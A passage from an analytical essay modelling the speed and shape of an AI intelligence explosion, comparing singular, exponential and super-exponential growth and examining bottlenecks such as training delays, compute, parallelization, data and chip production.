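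Li and colleagues reached a similar result in October 2026 from the economists' research equation. They point out that a new idea adds to the research workforce only after a company has deployed it, which may take months because training runs do. They write D for this delay:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ

In this model, research labour today depends on how good the software was D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now. Without the delay, growth leads to a singularity whenever r = λ/β is above 1. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r.

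To see why, consider any period of length D. The research labour available during it depends entirely on the software of the previous period, so labour has a finite maximum. The only remaining feedback within the period is A^(1−β), which gives slower-than-exponential growth because β is positive. A is therefore still finite when the period ends, so labour is also finite throughout the next period, and the same argument applies to every later one.

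If r is above 1, growth is still super-exponential. In the long run, log A grows by a factor of r over each delay. With a three-month delay and r of about 1.39, log A doubles every 6.4 months, so A again grows double exponentially.

The delay also slows growth well before the point where A would otherwise become infinite. This example uses Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, and assumes an initial pace that would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant and software that had not been improving before the start. A then reaches 500 times its starting value in about 15 months without a delay, and in about 31 months with a three-month delay. The delay adds this much time because the workforce is always three months out of date, and as growth speeds up, that lag means an ever larger gap in quality.

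Li and colleagues obtain the same result when improvements arrive at random times, though they haven't proved that long-run growth follows the same law in that version. They also limit the claim to models in which the delay applies to all research labour, and their proof doesn't hold if some improvements help research immediately. A company's own researchers may start using a better tool on the day they build it, so the importance of this exception depends on how much such immediate gains can achieve by themselves.

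Ord notes that a smooth equation in which the *whole* effect of A arrives after a fixed delay can't produce a singularity either. Li and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect, because it allows part of the feedback to be immediate.

### Whether the distinction matters below a ceiling

Both results depend on what a model does as time or capability goes to infinity. Real AI will presumably stop improving at some finite level, so a critic can object that singular and sub-singular growth may differ only in a part of the curve that real AI never reaches.

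The objection has merit. The table compares Chan and colleagues' singular example, where p is about 1.39, with sub-singular A log A growth. A starts at 2 in the sub-singular case, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases.

| Doublings | Total rise in A | Singular, p = 1.39 | Sub-singular, A log A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 10.6 months | 9.0 months |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 14.9 months |
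| 17 | 131,000 times | 18.8 months | 18.8 months |
| 20 | 1 million times | 18.9 months | 19.8 months |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ times | 19.0 months | 30.0 months |

The sub-singular path is ahead until A has risen more than a hundred-thousandfold. If improvement stops before then, people have less time on that path than on the singular one.

Growth that leads to a singularity can also be modest for nearly its whole course. Ord lists dA/dt = e^A among the equations with a singularity. If A starts at 0 and the singularity is a year away, A reaches only 0.7 after six months and about 17 one second before the singularity.

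This limits the value of any guarantee that growth won't be singular. Jafari and colleagues propose controls, such as caps on a data centre's power, that would rule out a singularity by keeping the blow-up integral infinite. But A log A growth also has an infinite blow-up integral, and it can still take A from 2 to 65,536 in four years, or in four weeks if the constant is large enough. A control that also capped capability, or its growth rate, would give people a much better idea of what to expect.

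Sandberg had used the same point about finite ranges to defend singular models. Some economists exclude equations with singularities because knowledge can't become infinite in finite time. One paper he discusses also rules out knowledge starting from zero at a finite date in the past, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a highly simplified model need not hold for all time.

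Ord concedes that his clean categories rely on an infinite range, but he hopes they will still be useful in practice. He notes that computer scientists classify algorithms by how their running time grows for arbitrarily large inputs, and that this is very helpful even though every real input is finite. He adds that nothing guarantees his categories will be useful for AI. The analogy is also imperfect, because a programmer can usually run an algorithm on inputs large enough to show the long-run pattern, while nobody knows how much room AI has to grow.

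Ord's stronger answer is that developers are very unlikely to be able to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. This limit may take effect long before A reaches a ceiling. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to design. Improving the main phase of training takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, in seconds. But these quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too. Eth and Davidson considered AI that repeatedly shortens its successors' training, but on Ord's account training time would also reach a minimum.

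Once generation time stops falling, growth depends on the gain per trip around the loop. If each trip still multiplies A by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. If the factor keeps rising, growth stays super-exponential without a singularity, as in the loop that adds A² every six months. Ord calls this the default for feedback loops. A floor on generation time rules out a singularity, but it gives no reason to expect the factor to keep rising, which indefinite super-exponential growth also requires.

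How much a minimum generation time matters over a finite range depends on how long that minimum is. The next table adds such a floor to the earlier example of chips that double in speed with every generation, where the generations would otherwise take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on.

| Shortest possible generation | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
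| One day | just under 4 years | 4 years and 9 days |
| One month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Three months | 5.3 years | 7.8 years |
| One year | 11 years | 21 years |

If generations can't get shorter than one day, growth never becomes infinite as the singular model predicts, but the model's date for a millionfold rise is still accurate to within nine days. If the minimum is one year, its date for the first thousandfold rise is off by seven years. Every row except the first is sub-singular, so that label doesn't separate a forecast of four years from one of 21. Knowing the length of the shortest generation is enough to tell them apart if the gain per generation is also known.

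## Exponential growth, and how shape relates to duration

A feedback loop can produce a fast takeoff even if its growth rate stays constant. Growth is then exponential, and the length of the takeoff depends only on the doubling time and the number of doublings needed. A thousandfold rise takes about 700 years at 1% growth a year, and about ten hours at one doubling an hour.

### A constant speed-up

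In Ord's example of a tenfold speed-up, which he writes as A(10t), a doubling that used to take 4.5 months takes about two weeks. The same rule applies to curves that aren't exponential. A straight line becomes a steeper straight line, and a plateau that would have been thirty years away is three years away.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) emphasizes the shape of growth. Suppose someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the payments. Their total earnings still rise in a straight line, only 0.5% more steeply. Someone who instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5%, and reinvests 80% of the interest, has a real feedback loop, and the holding grows exponentially. Yudkowsky concludes that a sustained loop changes a growth curve far more drastically than a single boost does. That is true of the curve's shape, but the bondholder's money takes almost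 18 years to double, so a large single boost can matter more than a slow sustained loop.

Sustaining a tenfold pace of progress is harder than reaching it. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by a thousand. With λ = 0.4, progress becomes about 16 times as fast. If labour then stays at its new level and β is 0.32, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by about 1.25. The pace falls below ten times its old value after about two doublings and returns to its old value after about twelve and a half. To follow A(10t), labour would have to keep growing, ten times as fast as before. When r is 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, better software supplies just enough extra labour to hold the pace steady.

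### From human speed to machine speed

Ord suggests another way for fast exponential growth to arise, as one stage of a longer process:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each trip round the loop. The doubling time falls, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Trips reach their minimum length. If each one still multiplies A by the same factor, A grows exponentially at machine speed.
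4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For the last stage, Ord suggests the equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The subtracted term has little effect while A is small compared with K, but it cuts the growth rate by a tenth when A reaches a tenth of K, and by half when A reaches half of K.

Ord gives no figures for these stages, so the ones here are invented to show how the stages fit together. Suppose A is 1 when AI begins to take over, and the next doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76.3% as long as the one before, until a doubling takes one month. The ceiling is one million.

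| Stage | Length | A at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 15.2 months | 64 |
| Machine-speed exponential growth, up to a tenth of the ceiling | 10.8 months | 100,000 |
| Levelling off, up to nine-tenths of the ceiling | 6.3 months | 900,000 |

The acceleration takes up almost half of the 32 months but contributes only six of the roughly twenty doublings. The rest happen while growth is merely exponential. Raising the ceiling to a billion would add only ten months, because a further thousandfold rise takes ten more doublings, at one a month.

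Nobody knows how high the real ceiling is. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Growth might stop much lower, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. Training data might also limit growth, since it lacks much of what people know but never put into words. A flaw in the AI that started the process could stop it even earlier. Two explosions might therefore end at quite different levels, and one that ended low enough wouldn't count as a takeoff by Bostrom's standard.

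Progress may also pause during a takeoff. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes chip engineers who run as software on the chips they design, a scenario Yudkowsky calls wholly unrealistic but useful for the arithmetic. Suppose the engineers get stuck on a problem that takes ten years of their own working time. If they already think and work 64 times as fast as people, the delay lasts 57 calendar days. This assumes that their robots and instruments have sped up by the same factor. A chemical process or clinical trial that takes ten years regardless of how fast the researchers think would still delay them by ten years.

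### The first nuclear reactor

The first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built by Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago, ran an exponential feedback loop in minutes. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction levels off if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

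Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, used Chicago Pile-1 to argue that a perfectly regular cycle can behave very differently on either side of a threshold. On 2 December 1942, k reached 1.0006, so each generation of fissions was only 0.06% larger than the last and a doubling took about 1,156 generations. Yet by Yudkowsky's account, the intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings multiplied it by about 16,000. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a retelling on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, gives the same figure. According to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, Fermi used the words of that title to announce the result.

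The value of k is well documented, but the doubling time is less certain. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, says that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the neutron-absorbing strips out. He also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes under the same conditions. If he meant the time to grow by a factor of 2.7, the intensity would have doubled every 1.4 minutes, which roughly agrees with the first figure. The difference matters over a long run. Doubling every minute for 28 minutes would have multiplied the intensity by about 268 million.

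The reaction in the same pile could also grow very slowly. With one control rod only a centimetre past the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

The pace of growth depended on a small minority of neutrons. A doubling time of two minutes and a k of 1.0006 imply an average generation time of about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons are released immediately and cause further fissions much sooner than that, but about 0.6% are released later, when fission products decay, and these raise the average. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been below 1 and the reaction could not have sustained itself.

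Yudkowsky writes that if the immediate neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. That figure looks too short for this kind of reactor. *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) gives a generation time of about a millisecond for a reactor that slows its neutrons down, which makes the doubling time about 1.2 seconds. Growth is exponential in every row of the table.

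| Condition of the pile | Doubling time | Time for 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Control rod 1 cm past critical | 4 hours | 56 hours |
| First run, by Yudkowsky's account | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
| All absorbers out, by Fermi's faster figure | 1 minute | 14 minutes |
| k = 1.0006 from immediate neutrons alone | 1.2 seconds | 16 seconds |

Between the two-minute row and the last one, k rises by only about 0.65%, but growth becomes a hundred times as fast. This is because the generation time becomes much shorter once the reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons.

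AI research has slow and quick loops too. If the quick ones could sustain growth without waiting for new training runs, the doubling time might shrink to days while growth stayed exponential. Yudkowsky calls an AI in this position "prompt critical". Ord expects the quick loops to run out of gains too soon to sustain such growth.

Yudkowsky called the comparison inexact because a reactor repeats the same reaction, while a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A self-improving AI would therefore grow less smoothly and less predictably. A commenter under *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* raised a more serious objection, which is that Fermi used a precise theory to predict that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI improvement. The reactor shows that exponential growth can be very fast, but it isn't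 evidence about how fast AI will improve.

### Loops weaker than exponential

A small model shows what happens when a loop exists but is too weak for exponential growth. Let R be all the AI research done so far, and let A here be the intelligence of the AI that does it. Research proceeds at a speed equal to the AI's intelligence, and intelligence depends on the research already done:

dR/dt = A

A = R^α

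If α is 1, twice as much accumulated research makes the AI twice as intelligent. If α is below 1, each further unit of research adds less than the one before. Combining the two equations gives

dA/dt = αA^(2 − 1/α)

This is the growth equation with p = 2 − 1/α. In the table, R and A start at 1 and time is in arbitrary units.

| α | p | Growth of A | Time to rise tenfold | Time to rise a thousandfold |
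|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −1 | As the square root of time | 149 | 1.5 million |
| 1/2 | 0 | Linear | 18 | 1,998 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | As the square of time | 6.5 | 92 |
| 1 | 1 | Exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | Singular | 0.68 | 0.97 |

Research speeds up in every row because A keeps rising. When α is below 1, the acceleration is too weak to overcome diminishing returns, so A grows more slowly than any exponential. If intelligence rises only as the logarithm of research, growth nearly stops. A is still below 17 after a million units of time, and reaches 30 only after about 370 billion.

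The model's result depends heavily on how much each discovery adds to the AI's intelligence. If each unit of research adds 10%, instead of a fixed amount or less, A is proportional to 1.1^R, p is 2 and growth is singular. Many tricks in computer science make a program faster by some percentage whatever its starting speed, though later tricks may take more work to find.

Even a weak loop can raise A quickly if its unit of time is short. The linear loop raises A a thousandfold in five and a half years if one unit is a day, while the exponential loop takes 69 years if one unit is a decade.

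### Five loops compared

The next table compares five loops over the same two distances, ten and forty doublings of A, which is again software quality. Ten doublings raise A about a thousandfold, and forty raise it about a trillionfold. Four of the loops take 4.5 months for their first doubling, and the other starts ten times as fast. None reaches a ceiling within forty doublings.

| Loop | Shape in the long run | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 40 doublings |
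|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Exponential | 45 | 180 |
| The same, after a one-off tenfold speed-up | Exponential | 4.5 | 18 |
| Each doubling takes 76.3% as long as the last | Singular | 17.7 | just under 19 |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than a month | Exponential | 19.2 | 49.2 |
| Every trip takes 4.5 months and delivers 31% more doublings than the last | Super-exponential, no singularity | 27 | 45 |

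The 76.3% comes from Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β. The 31% describes the same rate of acceleration, since 1 ÷ 0.763 is about 1.31, but here the gains get larger instead of the trips getting shorter. The sums are as follows:

- **Constant doublings:** 10 × 4.5 = 45 and 40 × 4.5 = 180. After the speed-up, each doubling takes 0.45 months, so the totals are 4.5 and 18.
- **Shrinking doublings:** n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.763ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.763) months. The total approaches 18.99 months but never reaches it.
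- **One-month minimum:** the first six doublings take 15.2 months. The seventh would take 0.89 months, so the minimum applies from there, adding 4 months for ten doublings and 34 for forty. This treats each doubling as one trip round the loop.
- **Fixed trips:** the trips deliver 1, 1.31, 1.72, 2.25, 2.95 and 3.86 doublings. Five trips give 9.2 doublings and six give 13.1, so the tenth arrives with the sixth trip, after 27 months. Nine trips give 33.4 and ten give 44.8, so the fortieth arrives after 45 months. Gains count only when a trip ends.

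The exponential loop is the fastest over both distances. The singular loop overtakes it only during the 43rd doubling, after A has grown more than four-trillion-fold. If improvement stops before then, the exponential loop reaches the stopping point first.

Over a limited number of doublings, acceleration saves as much time as some constant speed-up would. The 4.5-month exponential would need to run about 2.5 times as fast to match the singular loop over ten doublings, and about 9.5 times as fast over forty. The difference is small over three doublings, which take the exponential 13.5 months and the singular loop 10.6.

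The starting pace can easily outweigh an effect of this size. In the singular loop, ten doublings take 3.9 times as long as the first one, and any number of doublings takes at most 4.2 times as long. If the first doubling took 45 months instead of 4.5, the singular loop would need almost 15 years for ten doublings, while the ordinary exponential loop in the top row needs less than four years.

The one-month minimum adds only a month and a half over ten doublings, but 30 months over forty. As a result, the loop with the minimum reaches a thousandfold rise before the fixed-trip loop does, but reaches a trillionfold rise after it. A forecast of how long a takeoff will last therefore needs an estimate of the total rise as well as a growth curve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) addresses separately how fast progress will become and how much progress there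 will be before the explosion ends.

### Three shapes and three durations

Any of the three shapes can go with any of Bostrom's three durations. As an example of slow exponential growth, Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd. If computer performance kept doubling every two years, it would take about 250 years to cover the forty orders of magnitude between an ordinary machine and the physical limits of a one-kilogram computer. Forty orders of magnitude is about 133 doublings, so the more precise figure is about 266 years.

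The grid gives a case for each combination. Some are real processes or published models, and those marked "invented" are only arithmetic. The cases don't all involve the same quantity, and few describe the whole distance from human-level AI to superintelligence.

| Shape | Fast: minutes to days | Moderate: months to years | Slow: decades to centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Fermi's pile: about 14 doublings in 28 minutes | Hanson's future economy, doubling every month to every year: ten doublings in 10 months to 10 years | Lloyd's calculation: about 250 years to reach physical limits |
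| Super-exponential, no singularity | Invented: a loop that adds A² once a day, starting from 1, passes 3 million in five days | Invented: the fixed-trip loop above, with a thousandfold rise in 27 months | Kurzweil's double exponential, as an account of the history of technology |
| Singular | Invented: a first doubling of one day, then each 76.3% as long as the last, reaches its asymptote in 4.2 days | Solomonoff's chips, in Ord's version: four years to the asymptote | Kremer's model of world population, which covers a million years |

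Growth in Kremer's population model takes far longer than the centuries Bostrom allows for a slow takeoff, because the growth rate started so low that the population hardly seemed to change for most of that time.

Every cell in the grid has an entry, but none in the fast column is a published model of AI. To fit ten doublings into a week, an exponential loop would need to double about every 17 hours, roughly 200 times as fast as one doubling every 4.5 months. Forty doublings in a week would require one about every four hours. The singular case in the grid starts at one doubling a day, and its tenth doubling takes two hours. Training a new model takes far longer than any of these doubling times, so for AI, all three cells in the fast column depend on quick loops that can keep producing large gains without new training runs.

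Shape has a clearer effect on when progress happens within a takeoff. In the earlier comparison, the exponential loop completes forty doublings in 18 months and the singular loop completes them in 19. Halfway through its run, the exponential loop has completed twenty doublings, and A has risen a millionfold. At its own halfway point, the singular loop has completed fewer than three, and A has risen about sixfold, so about 37 doublings occur in the last nine and a half months.

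## Bottlenecks, and loops that include hardware

Automating AI research would give a company far more research labour, but its automated researchers would still share a limited number of chips. They would also have to coordinate their work, train new models and find suitable data, and they might depend on people for some tasks. Some of these limits would only delay a takeoff, but others could lower the growth exponent p enough to stop progress from accelerating, unless AI also improves the supply of chips.

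### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company runs a thousand times as many researchers on a fixed stock of chips, each has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. They could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but they may still have to test some ideas at full size.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of computing power halves relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use twice as much computing power per employee when σ is 1, and four times as much when σ is 2. When σ is 0 it will use no more than before, because each employee needs a fixed amount. The inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

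The table shows how σ affects automated research when labour and computing power start out equally important, total research effort starts at 1, and the stock of chips stays fixed.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
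| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

When σ is above 1, singular growth requires the usual condition that the returns to research, r, exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed 1, so if labour accounts for a third of spending, r must be above 3. When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and growth can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which seems unlikely. But the ceiling may be too high to matter for a long time. With σ at 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour still raises effort 17-fold.

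Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived these conditions and tried to estimate σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used headcount, pay and chip rental prices to compare each company's computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more computing power per employee, which gave an estimate for σ of 2.58. On this evidence, labour can easily replace computing power, and a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion.

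They then repeated the estimate, counting experiments about the size of a company's leading models instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

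Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of full-size experiments, which is the quantity the second estimate depends on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90% of research and development computing went to experiments. Using a different constant ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years would.

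The higher estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Accounting for the size of training runs reversed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

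Even if full-size experiments are essential, AI might learn to predict their results from smaller ones. If experiments a thousandth of the size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain wouldn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model, but if AI kept getting better at these predictions, computing power would gradually become less of a constraint.

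A fixed stock of chips could also limit the gains from better algorithms, because some algorithms work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used in training and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect.

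In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought concedes that this problem could very plausibly block an explosion driven by software alone. If algorithms improved only half as fast without growth in training runs, r would halve, and an estimate of 1.39 would fall to about 0.7. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit it.

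### How many researchers can work at once

The standard research equation allows for duplicated work but puts no limit on how fast progress can be. With λ = 0.4, a million times as many researchers make progress 250 times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it about 63,000 times as fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that the lack of a limit is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

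Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for the technology that divides up their work and recombines the results. His example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million automated researchers. If the available tools could coordinate only a million of them, the other 19 million would add nothing until the tools improved.

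The limit has two main causes. First, some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

What happens to growth depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result holds, and growth is singular when r is above 1.
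- If it improves more slowly than that, but fast enough for growth to keep accelerating, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it rise indefinitely.

The next table shows these cases with Chan and colleagues' values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. It assumes that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises as A^s, where A is software quality, and that this number is the binding limit from the start. The first doubling of A takes 4.5 months in every row.

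| s | p | Growth | Time for ten doublings of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | Singular | 18 months |
| 0.85 | 1.18 | Singular, but slower | 27 months |
| 0.72 | 1.00 | Exponential | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | Slower than exponential | almost 12 years |

Nobody has measured s. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical estimates of r contain little information about the other limit. He therefore considers an r above 1 necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs.

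AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, but the number of AI researchers could still grow past that higher limit. Copies of one model also tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI can also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by getting better at choosing what to work on.

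Trammell proposes an experiment to help settle the question. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. They could then see how many agents could work on the problem before adding more stopped helping, and whether better coordination tools raised that number.

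### Training time

Many software improvements help only after a company has trained a new model, which takes about three months for a leading system. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

By his central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to p = 1.2. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. The company can use one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a more capable model in the same time. The cycle then takes six doublings to double its pace instead of five, so p falls to about 1.17 and acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger when progress would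 otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software were enough to double its pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two, and p would fall from 2 to 1.5.

These figures assume that companies have been shortening their training runs as research sped up. Davidson also models a more abrupt case where AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the time from full automation to the point where the model becomes infinite.

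| Doublings of software before its pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The bottom row also assumes a faster starting pace. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes about three months when the explosion begins. It could go faster if training runs were shortened beforehand, or if large gains came from improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running the same model.

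His argument depends on training runs continuing to get shorter. Davidson notes that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't do enough of the training in parallel, and they might not be able to, given Trammell's point about computations that have to wait for earlier ones. If progress depends on training and training has a minimum length, growth can't be singular.

### Data

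AI models also learn from data, and much of the best data comes from people. For instance, companies pay experts to record how they solve difficult problems. Once AI is better at research than any person, it will have to produce better examples than people can. It will also have to master techniques that nobody has written about. Today's models have learned about the transformer from millions of articles and programs, but no such material would exist for a technique that AI invented last week.

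Forethought expects both problems to slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. AI can already learn some skills beyond human level by trial and error, and it could produce better examples by thinking for longer. Software progress also doesn't require ever more data, because part of that progress is learning the same things from less, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments.

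The main argument is that the extra difficulty should be about the same at every step. Suppose each doubling of A takes 76.3% as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' example, and the lack of human data makes every doubling take 50% longer. Ten doublings then take about 27 months instead of 18, but p is unchanged because each doubling still takes 76.3% as long as the last.

This conclusion fails if the difficulty keeps increasing. If the lack of data lengthened each doubling by a further 31% compared with the one before, it would cancel the acceleration, and growth would be exponential. Forethought gives reasons to expect a one-time slowdown but no measurements. It also accepts that a lack of data might delay the start of the process, because there are few recorded examples of skills such as good judgement about which research to pursue.

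### Tasks that AI can't do

If people still have to do part of the research, that part eventually limits the overall speed. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, with each part waiting for the other. Research becomes ten times as fast, and it can't get any faster unless AI takes over more of the work. If AI does 99%, the limit rises to a hundred times the original speed.

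The same can happen when AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training requires two processes. If each accounts for half the total cost and AI makes one of them almost free, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect such uneven progress to produce "growth spurts", where improvement accelerates and then stalls until AI can also help with the slower-improving part.

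*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026, National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155) studies what happens when AI automates several kinds of research to different degrees. It treats research as a network of sectors, where progress in one sector can make research in others more productive. Higher economic output also funds more research. In the model, growth becomes super-exponential if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

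With one sector, the condition is that p is above 1. With several, the model uses a grid of numbers, each giving the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when the level of another rises by 1%. The grid's largest eigenvalue, which combines the strength of all the loops into a single number, replaces p.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Growth can therefore explode in the model without AI taking over most of the economy's research.

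They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Automating more tasks raises the limit on the speed of research. In the 90% example, the limit rises 2.5-fold each time AI takes over 60% of the work that people still do, which happens about every four months on Tadepalli's figures. But a few tasks might take much longer to automate than the rest, and the limit would then stop rising.

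### From software to chip factories

Most of the bottlenecks discussed so far arise when AI improves software on a fixed stock of chips. If AI also helps to design and manufacture chips, that stock becomes part of the feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three loops: one in which AI improves its software, one in which it improves chip technology, and one in which it increases the number of chips that factories produce.

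The table gives their rough estimates. The fourth column is the chance that the loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column shows how far the loop could raise effective computing power before reaching physical limits. Effective computing power counts both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the software.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
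|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | All work in building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy available on Earth |

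They expect AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own work to produce training data. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on to their apprentices. Chip production also requires advanced robots.

The chance of acceleration rises down the table because more of the inputs grow with the output. Forethought's analysis suggests that each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, though physical limits and a lack of experiments could reduce this. For production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories. If robot designs also improved, output would more than double, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.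 Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops.

Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate can do so together. As an invented example, let S be software quality and H the quality of chips:

dS/dt = aS^0.9 × H^0.3

dH/dt = bH^0.8 × S^0.3

If H never changes, software has p = 0.9, and if S never changes, chips have p = 0.8, so growth in either one alone gradually slows. But improvements in each also speed up research on the other. Growth in both accelerates because the product of these two cross-effects, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, is larger than the product of the amounts by which the two loops fall short of 1, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

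The next table assumes that software starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months and chips at one every two years.

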